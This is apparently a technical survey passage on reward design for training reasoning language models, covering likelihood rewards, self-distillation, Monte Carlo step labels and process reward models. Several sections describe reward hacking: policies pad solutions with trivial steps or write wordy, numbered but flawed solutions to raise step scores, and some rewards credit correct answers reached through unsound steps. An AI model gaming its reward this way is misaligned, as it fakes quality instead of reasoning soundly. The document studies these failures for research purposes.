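Averaging the token probabilities rather than multiplying them makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely token. Increasing the first probability in (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues used a length-normalised product instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

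Removing the correction for $r'$ lowered the score on the same test by 2.7 points. This seems odd because every rollout on a question has the same $r'$, so GRPO would cancel it anyway. The benefit may come from the clipping, which gives zero reward to any rollout whose reasoning makes the answer less probable.

Training on 77,000 questions outside mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Ordinary RLVR with a rule-based checker reached 52.6%, and a method with a trained 1.5B checker reached 52.0%. The lead over RLVR was wider on Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3% against 38.5%, so the advantage is not limited to Qwen.

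Human annotators also labelled responses to 100 questions, and the probability reward separated correct from incorrect responses better than either kind of checker. But the labels concerned the answers. A simple identity, which Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) set out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, suggests that the reward should not be expected to do more than check them:

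$$\pi(y^* \mid q, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{y = y^*}\big]$$

The probability of the whole reference answer after a trace equals the average outcome reward the model would get by answering many times from that trace. Using the probability removes the noise of sampling one answer, but it rewards the same thing. RLPR averages over tokens instead, which does not help it detect a bad step. The policy cannot copy the reference answer because it has not seen it, but the rhombus solution that reached 480 through faulty reasoning would still earn close to full reward.

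Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several such rewards on Qwen and Llama models. On mathematics with short answers, all of them did about as well as outcome rewards or slightly better. On long answers such as proofs, the probability of the exact reference text was so small that training on it stalled. Training on log-probability still worked, but it made the models' reasoning very short, and the results only matched those of training on the answers with no reasoning.

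### Scoring steps against a reference chain

Probabilistic Process Supervision, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues introduced in *P2S* (2026), extends the idea to individual steps. The policy first sees a question with its known answer and writes several candidate chains of reasoning. The method keeps the one that makes the answer most probable. It then cuts each ordinary rollout into equal pieces and scores the piece $z_i$ by how much the text so far helps to predict some remaining part of the reference chain:

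$$r(z_i) = \max_t \big[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the rollout up to and including $z_i$, $s_t$ is the reference chain from position $t$ onward, and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the rollout so far with its content masked. The reward for the last piece is instead the log-probability of the known answer, and later pieces are weighted more heavily in the total.

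Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical questions and on DROP, a set of reading questions that involve arithmetic and sorting. Three model judges checked the answers. Accuracy on DROP was 70.7%, compared with 67.6% for RLPR and 68.4% for the same training without the step reward. Accuracy on the medical questions was 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for RLPR.

The choice of reference chain matters a great deal. With a randomly chosen candidate, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, lower than with no step reward. But the score used to choose the chain is open to the same answer leak that Cetin and colleagues had to penalise. The writer of the candidates has seen the answer, and a chain that merely repeats the answer would score well because it makes that answer highly probable.

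Probabilistic Process Supervision also does little about lucky answers. It uses the step reward only when every rollout in a group is wrong, so the policy can learn from partly correct attempts. If any rollout succeeds, the outcome alone decides the reward.

### When the writer can see the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how students perform after imitating reasoning written with the answer in view. Qwen3-8B wrote two traces for each of 935 problems, one from the question alone and one after seeing the answer and a request to reach it. All the traces reached the correct answer. A copy of the model trained on the question-only traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500 and 71.7% on recent AIME problems, while a copy trained on the traces written with the answer scored 78.9% and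 44.4%.

Traces written by a model that could see the answer stated it within the first fifth of the text 47% of the time, compared with 27% for traces written without seeing it. These early statements caused much of the harm to students' scores. Students trained only on traces with an early statement scored 64.2%, but deleting the line where the answer first appeared raised this to 88.8%. The instruction mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer but told it to derive the answer first, the student trained on the resulting traces scored 90.7%.

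This fits the failure of Cetin and colleagues' teacher without its penalty for text that only makes sense to a writer who knows the answer. This does not mean that reasoning written without seeing the answer is always better. In another experiment, Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B model on outcome rewards and used its unedited traces to prepare a student for further reinforcement learning. That student finally scored 38.6%, compared with 50.5% for one prepared with the teacher's explanations. Lee and colleagues' model could already solve nearly all of MATH-500, so it had little need of the answer.

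Some related methods check for leaks more directly. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model writes hints to help another model explore, and a judge found the answer in 0.44% of the hints. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions and penalises rewrites that make the answer too much easier to predict. The same penalty would not suit explanations, which are supposed to make the answer easier to predict.

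### Helpful explanations that are unsound

Preventing leaks does not ensure that the reasoning is sound. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. A student model familiar with the trick would still assign a high probability to every word of an explanation that used it. Under the surprise penalty, that explanation could even score better than one based on a valid method that the student seldom uses.

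In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that edits a student model's own attempts and keeps the version from which a frozen copy of the student best predicts the answer. They acknowledge that familiar wording can preserve a wrong step, and that recovering the answer does not prove the steps correct. Training on these explanations still gave a score of 68.6% on a set of questions unlike those in training, compared with 47.9% after training on answers alone.

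The closest thing to a direct test is training student models on traces known to be wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues, whose problem set Cetin and colleagues used, found that student models still learned from traces full of false arithmetic, but randomising every digit cut average accuracy to 2.7%.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) checked the students' reasoning as well as their answers. In one comparison, students trained on incorrect traces answered correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 82.0% for students trained on correct ones. But they got a classification step in their own traces right only 21.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the other group. A student's answer accuracy can therefore hide most of the difference between sound and unsound teaching. Across three sets of questions, incorrect traces produced the best answers on one, correct traces on another, and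 training without traces on the third. The experiments did not use a likelihood reward to choose the traces, so they don't show how often such a reward would prefer the unsound one.

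## Token-level rewards from the same model given extra information

Cetin and colleagues penalised their teacher for words that only a reader of the solution would expect. On-policy self-distillation makes the same comparison but rewards such words. The model first attempts a question without help, then re-scores its attempt with a correct solution, a demonstration or an error message added to its prompt. Tokens that become more probable earn a positive reward, and those that become less probable earn a negative one.

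Researchers call the unaided model the student and the informed one the self-teacher, although the two have the same or nearly the same weights. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the extra information as privileged because the model will not normally have it after training. The self-teacher only scores existing text, which takes much less time than generating a new attempt.

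### The reward for one token

Let $x$ be the question, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the attempt, and $z$ the extra information. The reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In one attempt at the problem of the car that drives out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h, the model is right to divide 240 km by 5 hours but gets 46 instead of 48. The attempt's last five tokens might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

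| Token | Probability without the solution | Probability with the solution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 40% | 60% | +0.41 |
| / | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
| = | 95% | 96% | +0.01 |
| 46 | 10% | 1% | −2.30 |

In the earlier example, GRPO gave every token in this rollout, including the correct ones, an advantage of −0.58. Here, without any step labels, nearly all of the penalty falls on the mistake.

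However, the reward depends on how likely a token is under the informed model, not on whether it is correct, so a valid step could score badly if the solution in the prompt uses a different approach. Most methods also move the student's whole next-token distribution towards the self-teacher's, not just the probabilities of the tokens in the attempt. This would directly make 48 more likely in the last position.

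### Methods and early results

Three versions appeared in January 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the self-teacher receives a reference solution. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, SDFT, uses expert demonstrations to teach a model new skills one after another. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the model's own correct solutions and messages from the environment, such as a program's error report.

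Zhao and colleagues used OPSD to train Qwen3 models on mathematics. At its best checkpoint, the 1.7B model averaged 43.4% on three competition tests, compared with 37.7% for GRPO, but the 4B and 8B models led GRPO by less than a point. OPSD used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per question, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Stylistic words, such as those connecting steps of reasoning, could change in probability more than mathematical tokens, so the researchers capped each token's contribution to keep style from dominating the training signal.

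SDPO has the most detailed results. In its simplest setting, the program checks only the answer. The self-teacher's prompt contains the question and a correct solution from the same group of rollouts, if there is one. At each position, the training loss compares the student with the self-teacher over the student's 100 or so most likely tokens. The self-teacher's weights slowly follow the student's to keep training stable. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The table gives the best accuracy within five hours of training.

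| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO averages about 70%, compared with 67% for GRPO. More than two thirds of that lead comes from one of the ten comparisons, Olmo3-7B on chemistry, and GRPO scores higher in three of the others.

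The coding experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where failed attempts also produce error messages and failing test cases. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed only a quarter of the attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues then varied what the self-teacher saw.

| Extra information | Accuracy after 60 steps |
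|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error output alone did not beat GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO had 20 more steps. Error output helped only when combined with a correct solution. Showing the self-teacher the original attempt made it tend to repeat that attempt.

The method also depends on the model's ability to use what is in its prompt. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

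### What the token rewards add up to

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what this reward measures. The Bayesian identity behind In-Context RLVR allows its sum over the whole attempt $y$ to be read in two directions:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_t r_t &= \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi(y \mid x)} && \text{how much the information helps to predict the attempt}\\ &= \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x, y)}{\pi(z \mid x)} && \text{how much the attempt helps to predict the information}\end{aligned}$$

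This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between attempt and feedback, which measures how much more likely each makes the other. The five rewards in the example sum to about −1.7, so the solution makes those tokens 5.6 times less probable. By the identity, the tokens make the solution less probable by the same factor.

If $z$ is a worked demonstration of another question, the second line is the gain on a single reference, which Evidence Gain averages over many. Self-distillation then calculates the same quantity from how much the demonstration raises the probability of the attempt, while Evidence Gain uses how much the attempt raises the probability of the demonstration. But self-distillation normally uses information about the question being attempted, so, unlike Evidence Gain, it can reward an attempt just for giving the right answer.

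The first line is always true, but the second is true only if the model's predictions behave like parts of one consistent probability distribution. Shen and colleagues tested a consequence of this on multiple-choice questions. They told the model in turn that the answer was A, B, C or D, and checked whether its unaided prediction was a weighted mixture of the four informed ones. The match was almost exact on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B and on 80 of 100 for OLMo-3-7B.

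This is weak support because a model that has just been given the answer B nearly always answers B. The four informed predictions are therefore close to pure A, B, C and D, and nearly any prediction can be written as a mixture of those. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers only one position and does not establish the assumption for the rest of a solution.

### Removing credit that would fit any question

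An attempt can help predict the feedback for reasons that have little to do with the question. In one of Shen and colleagues' coding examples, the word "import" and a stock opening about solving the problem efficiently earned as much reward as the choice of algorithm.

Their correction, CREDIT, keeps the attempt and the feedback but replaces the question with another from the same batch. If the self-teacher still expects a token, the token is generic. With $x'_1, \dots, x'_C$ as the replacement questions, the corrected reward is

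$$R_t = r_t - \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log \pi(y_t \mid x'_k, z, y_{<t})$$

The experiments used one replacement question and $\lambda = 0.1$. If the self-teacher gives "240" a probability of 2% and "=" 90% after a swap to an unrelated question, the reward for "240" rises from 0.41 to 0.80, while the reward for "=" rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. In the coding example, the correction emphasised words specific to the problem, such as "swap", and discouraged "median", which belonged to a wrong algorithm.

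| Average over science and tool use | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 54.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 49.8% accuracy when trained with CREDIT, compared with 48.1% with SDPO, and each training step took only 1% longer. Stronger corrections did worse. The gains are uncertain because the margins of error on individual tasks are 5 to 12 points. Over half of the improvement on OLMo-3-7B comes from biology, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%.

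CREDIT distinguishes question-specific text from generic text, but it does not test whether the reasoning is sound. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid step that is highly specific to the question. The self-teacher would assign it a low probability in a problem about a triangle, so the correction would raise its reward.

### Learning from the model's own correct solutions

Ordinary RLVR supplies no reference solutions. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, show the self-teacher one of the model's correct attempts and use the result in a more limited way. Their method, SC-GRPO, first measures how much this attempt changes the prediction at each position of another rollout:

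$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \qquad f_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + c}$$

It then multiplies GRPO's update at that token by $f_t$. The outcome reward still determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher affects only the size of that change. The constant $c$ is normally the 75th percentile of $D_t$ in the batch, so most tokens receive less than half their usual update.

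Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 47.4% across mathematics, coding and two tests of multi-step computer tasks, compared with 39.4% with GRPO and 41.6% with DAPO. When the researchers instead added a loss that pulled the student towards the self-teacher, all five versions did worse than GRPO on LiveCodeBench. They argue that if correct solutions take different routes, matching all of them produces an average that may not be a workable solution.

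Shan and colleagues recognise that a correct attempt can contain mistakes. In the fraction example, one of the four correct rollouts crossed out the sixes. To weight that rollout, the method shows the self-teacher one of the three that divided by 16. The model's predictions with and without this extra information differ most where the rollout begins crossing out the sixes. The difference $D_t$ might be 0.9 there and 0.01 at a routine word. With $c = 0.1$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.09.

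The unsound step therefore keeps most of its positive update, while the harmless words around it lose theirs. The same happens to the division by 16 when the reference is the lucky solution. Disagreement shows where two solutions differ but not which one is sound.

SDPO handles lucky answers no better. When an attempt succeeds, SDPO gives the self-teacher that same attempt as the correct solution, which would tend to make every token in the attempt more probable, including the crossing out. SDPO might also use the lucky solution as the example for a failed attempt at the same question.

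SC-GRPO uses ordinary GRPO when a group has only one correct rollout. Including those groups in the weighting made the model's outputs lose variety, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 41.4% to 38.6%. But GRPO gives a lucky answer its largest advantage in these same groups, so the method doesn't protect against lucky answers where protection would be most useful.

A bad reference could still do little harm if its content hardly matters. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher only a final answer, which was sometimes deliberately wrong.

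| Answer shown to the self-teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Correct | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| Wrong, by a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Wrong, at random | 40.8% | 56.9% |

Wrong answers had about the same effect as right ones, improving one model and damaging the other. Lucky solutions might therefore do little harm in OPSD, but only because the method makes little use of the information given to the self-teacher. This test did not include full solutions with a hidden flaw.

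### Gains that disappear on new problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, found a similar problem with SDPO's coding result. The original experiment used the same LiveCodeBench problems for training and testing, and held back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half the problems out of training. The table gives the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 steps.

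| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO's self-teacher had both execution feedback and successful solutions here, but training did not improve results on new problems. Qwen3-8B gained 18.4 points on the problems it trained on, even when scored on held-back test cases. SDPO-trained models also wrote fewer distinct programs per problem, which suggests memorisation. Shen and colleagues followed the original LiveCodeBench set-up, so CREDIT's coding gain may not carry over to new problems either. Shan and colleagues also reused problems in their coding test, but their model kept a 5.2% relative lead over DAPO on Codeforces, a separate set of contest problems.

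In science and tool use, SDPO and GRPO ended with nearly the same average accuracy on the subject they had trained on. But training with SDPO on any one science subject lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested OPSD with the solution removed from the self-teacher's prompt or replaced with the solution to another problem. Qwen3 models can answer more directly or write a long exploratory trace first, which is called thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues had paired a student that answered directly with a self-teacher in thinking mode, so the two differed in more than access to the solution. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics competitions.

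| Self-teacher's prompt | Tested with thinking | Tested without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Solution to another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |

The large gains without thinking came from learning to imitate thinking mode. Removing the solution made them larger.

Adhinarta and colleagues also calculated whether a small update by each method would raise the reward on unseen problems. They scored how closely the update's direction matched the direction that would raise this reward fastest, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 in both mathematics and coding, while the self-distillation methods OPSD and SDPO scored −0.16 and −0.17. The self-distillation updates varied much less from run to run, but they consistently pointed in a direction that would lower the reward.

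Li, Xue and colleagues found that OPSD's performance also depends on the state of the model. When they applied it to a Qwen3-4B base model that had just learned to imitate worked solutions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 34.7% to 2.0%. OPSD's main attraction is that it needs little compute. On Qwen3-1.7B, 50 steps of OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and reached 38.0% accuracy, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. However, OPSD left the 4B and 8B models less accurate than when they started.

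### Writing as if the answer were known

We might expect some of these failures because the student is trained to write, without seeing the solution, what the same model would write after reading it. The student can get closer to this target on training questions by memorising their answers. It has no memorised answer to a new question, but it may have learned to write as confidently as if it had read the solution.

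There is some evidence of this change in style. Adhinarta and colleagues cite studies in which self-teachers seldom used words such as "wait" and "perhaps", so training on their predictions suppressed the student's self-correction. Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a self-teacher, both without thinking mode. The share of solutions containing "wait" fell from 31.6% to 18.2%, and signs of self-correction fell from 35.7% to 21.0%. However, across three model sizes, the average length of solutions more than doubled while accuracy hardly changed.

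Hübotter and colleagues interpret fewer hesitations as better reasoning. SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, and usually more accurate on the trained tasks. In their example, the model has to choose among four values for a molecule's distribution coefficient, a measure of how the molecule divides between oil and water. The GRPO-trained model writes 5,549 tokens, including that it is going in circles, and picks the wrong value. The SDPO-trained model writes 764 tokens, in which it discusses the molecule's polarity, gives a typical range of 2.0 to 3.0 and picks 2.61, the only option in that range.

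That answer is correct and much easier to read, but it depends on a range that the quoted passage states without calculating it. The model may know enough chemistry to estimate the range, or it may have learned to surround a guess with plausible remarks. We can't tell which from accuracy and length. A better test would count how often the model's solutions to new questions commit to an answer before giving reasons for it, much as Lee, Lee and colleagues did for traces written with the answer in view.

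## Step scores learned from answer labels

Checking answers takes very little work, so researchers have looked for ways to use answer checks to score individual steps. One method completes a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct. Another trains a model on whether solutions reach the correct answer, then calculates a reward for each token from the model's probabilities. These methods need no human step labels, but they learn only from whether final answers are correct.

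### Counting successful endings

The best-known version of the counting method comes from *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a language model writes $N$ continuations from that point and a program checks their answers. If $c$ of them are correct, the step gets one of two labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

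Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation because it relies on random samples. A PRM then learns to predict the labels, so it can score new steps without writing continuations.

The table shows three possible steps in the problem about the car that drives out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h. The answer is an average speed of 48 km/h. Each step has eight continuations, and the counts are invented.

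| Step | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each leg as 120 km | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Says the average speed is 50, halfway between 60 and 40 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Writes the total time as d/60 + d/40 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is false, but three continuations still reach 48. In two of them, the model notices that the car spends longer at the lower speed and starts again. In the third, it guesses 48 by adjusting 50 downwards. The last step is correct but scores zero, because this model always makes a mistake when it adds the fractions. The labels therefore reflect what the model is likely to do next, which is only loosely related to whether the step is true.

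Hard labels also become more lenient as the number of continuations grows. If a false step leads to the right answer 10% of the time, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. *Math-Shepherd* compared its labels with human judgements of 160 steps in grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more continuations.

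A false step sometimes produces the right answer without any later recovery or guess. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but leaves the correct value, 1/4, so nearly every continuation would be correct and the step would get full marks under either label.

Training on these scores improved accuracy. On grade-school problems, Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step scores and to 81.8% with a reward model that scored whole solutions. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step scores and to 31.3% with whole-solution scores. The comparison did not include direct answer checks, so it doesn't show that step scores beat RLVR.

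### What Monte Carlo labels teach a scorer

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRMs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on such labels. The team used the ProcessBench benchmark to test whether each PRM could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions to a problem and counted how often the chosen solution had the correct answer.

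| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Correct choice from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the fewest training examples. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own Monte Carlo labels was slightly better at choosing correct answers. They explain that this second test scores only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for approving a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning. None of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

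The team then kept only the examples where the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Some methods skip the PRM and use Monte Carlo counts directly during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, branch each rollout at a few influential steps and measure the success rate $V$ after each one. Apart from a scaling factor, the advantage of step $s$ is

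$$\big[V(s) - V(\text{start})\big] + \big[V(s) - V(\text{previous branching point})\big]$$

The method gives a step credit for raising the chance of success. With a 7B model, it averaged 68.7% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 66.3% for GRPO and 66.9% for an earlier branching method. It has no learned scorer to exploit, but a false step that leads to the right answer still gets a large advantage.

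### Reading token rewards from a probability ratio

Writing fresh continuations is slow. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that gives every token a reward without them. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

The method uses two language models that start out identical. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, and the scorer $\pi_\phi$ learns from answer checks. For a solution $y$ to a given question, the score is

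$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}}_{r_t}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, 0.05 in the experiments. Training raises $r(y)$ for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. Because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, the score splits into token rewards $r_t$ with no further labels. If the reference model gives a mistaken "46" a probability of 10% and the scorer gives it 2%, the token's reward is 0.05 × log(0.2), or about −0.08.

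Any sum can be split into its terms, so it isn't obvious that these terms mean anything. Suppose the first $t$ tokens are fixed and the reference model finishes the solution at random. The average probability ratio over all possible endings is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\leq t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\leq t})} \sum_{\text{endings}} \pi_\phi(\text{ending} \mid y_{\leq t}) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\leq t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\leq t})}$$

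because the scorer's probabilities for all the endings add up to 1. The ratio on the left is $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, so taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right] = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t$$

The running total is therefore a forecast of the final score, averaged over possible endings with more weight on the best ones. Each token's reward is the change it makes to that forecast. Like a Monte Carlo label, the running total estimates how well the solution is likely to turn out, but without generating the endings.

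During reinforcement learning, the method adds these rewards to the outcome reward $R$. Leaving out an optional discount for later tokens, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \big(R - \bar R\big) + \sum_{s \geq t} \big(r_s - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar r$ are the average outcome and token rewards of the other rollouts on the question. At first the scorer and the reference model are the same, so every $r_t$ is zero. After each batch of rollouts, the scorer learns from their answers, which the training program has already checked.

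Updating the scorer proved essential. Cui and colleagues also tried a scorer trained in advance on 500,000 additional examples. When they left it fixed, it was at first highly accurate at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but it got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated scorers became more accurate. Starting from a plain copy of the policy worked better than starting from the scorer trained in advance.

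The researchers began with a 7B Qwen model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. They trained it for 240 steps with four reinforcement learning algorithms, with and without the token rewards.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |

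The token rewards helped in all four cases, although the gain with GRPO was less than half the gain with RLOO. With RLOO, each training step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but the model reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. The token rewards were also much faster than sampling. A run took 1.2 hours with PRIME and 13.9 hours with VinePPO, which estimates the value of reasoning steps from fresh continuations, and the accuracy was about the same.

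Cui and colleagues did not check whether the solutions became sounder. Updating the scorer keeps it accurate about answers, so it protects against high scores for wrong solutions, but not for solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

### How policies exploit step scores

A fixed PRM is easier to exploit, especially if the reward depends on the average step score. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.70. Adding six trivial restatements that score 0.98 each raises the average to 0.89 without fixing the bad step. Summing the scores has a similar weakness, because sums accumulate the PRM's errors and let a model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

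Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Beyond Correctness* when they added the average step score to the outcome reward. The policy wrote longer and longer solutions with repetitive steps, and its word choice lost nearly all variety. It ended up less accurate than a policy trained with ordinary GRPO.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) replaced the answer check with the product of the step scores. Extra steps cannot raise this product because each score is at most 1, but the policy found other ways to exploit the scorer. A 1.5B model trained this way got 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for GRPO. On hard problems, its solutions received an average score of 0.51 from the PRM that supplied the reward and 0.03 from another PRM. Their example of an exploit is a wordy solution in neatly numbered steps with a basic reasoning error. The drop was much smaller for a 7B model, which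 scored 61.0% compared with 61.7% for GRPO.

### PROF, which uses the scores to select rollouts

PROF, a method by Ye and colleagues, uses step scores to select rollouts for training and leaves them out of the reward. The policy generates more rollouts than training will use, and a PRM scores their steps. PROF separates the correct rollouts from the wrong ones and ranks each group by average step score, with a penalty for solutions that have only one step or too many. It keeps the highest-scoring correct rollouts and the lowest-scoring wrong ones, balancing the numbers of each as closely as possible. GRPO then trains the policy on the selected rollouts with the usual outcome reward.

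If PROF keeps four of the eight rollouts in the 16/64 example and the PRM recognises the bad steps, those four are two of the three that divide by 16 and two of the three that are wrong from the first line. So training doesn't reward crossing out the sixes or discourage the good halvings in rollout 5.

PROF does not reward a wrong answer, even one with a high step score. But its selection of solutions still acts somewhat like a reward, because training reinforces the kinds of correct solution that are kept most often. A policy could therefore learn to write correct solutions in a style that the PRM scores highly.

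The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. One version of PROF selects wrong rollouts at random and uses the PRM only for correct ones.

| Model | GRPO | Step scores added to reward | PROF, correct rollouts only | PROF, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

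Ranking the correct rollouts helped all three models. Ranking the wrong ones as well hurt the Llama model, perhaps because the PRM came from the Qwen family and scored Llama's solutions less reliably. Selecting rollouts at random from both sets was only slightly better than GRPO, which suggests that most of the gain came from the scores. PROF generates extra rollouts, but it still beat GRPO when both used the same amount of computation.

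The evidence about soundness is weaker. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.3% of the correct answers that the 7B model gave before training. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct answers, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would remove about 50%. About 18% of the answers PROF kept would still have flawed reasoning.

Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. If these figures are comparable with the one from before training, outcome rewards alone brought most of the improvement, as Wen and colleagues' theory predicts. PROF's further reduction of two percentage points is encouraging but small, and it depends on one judge.

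Ye and colleagues also generated eight completions from each step of the trained models' solutions. The success rate was higher for PROF on all five benchmarks, by 9% to 37%. But this measures how often the model goes on to succeed, so it has the same weakness as a Monte Carlo label.

### Limiting step scores within the reward

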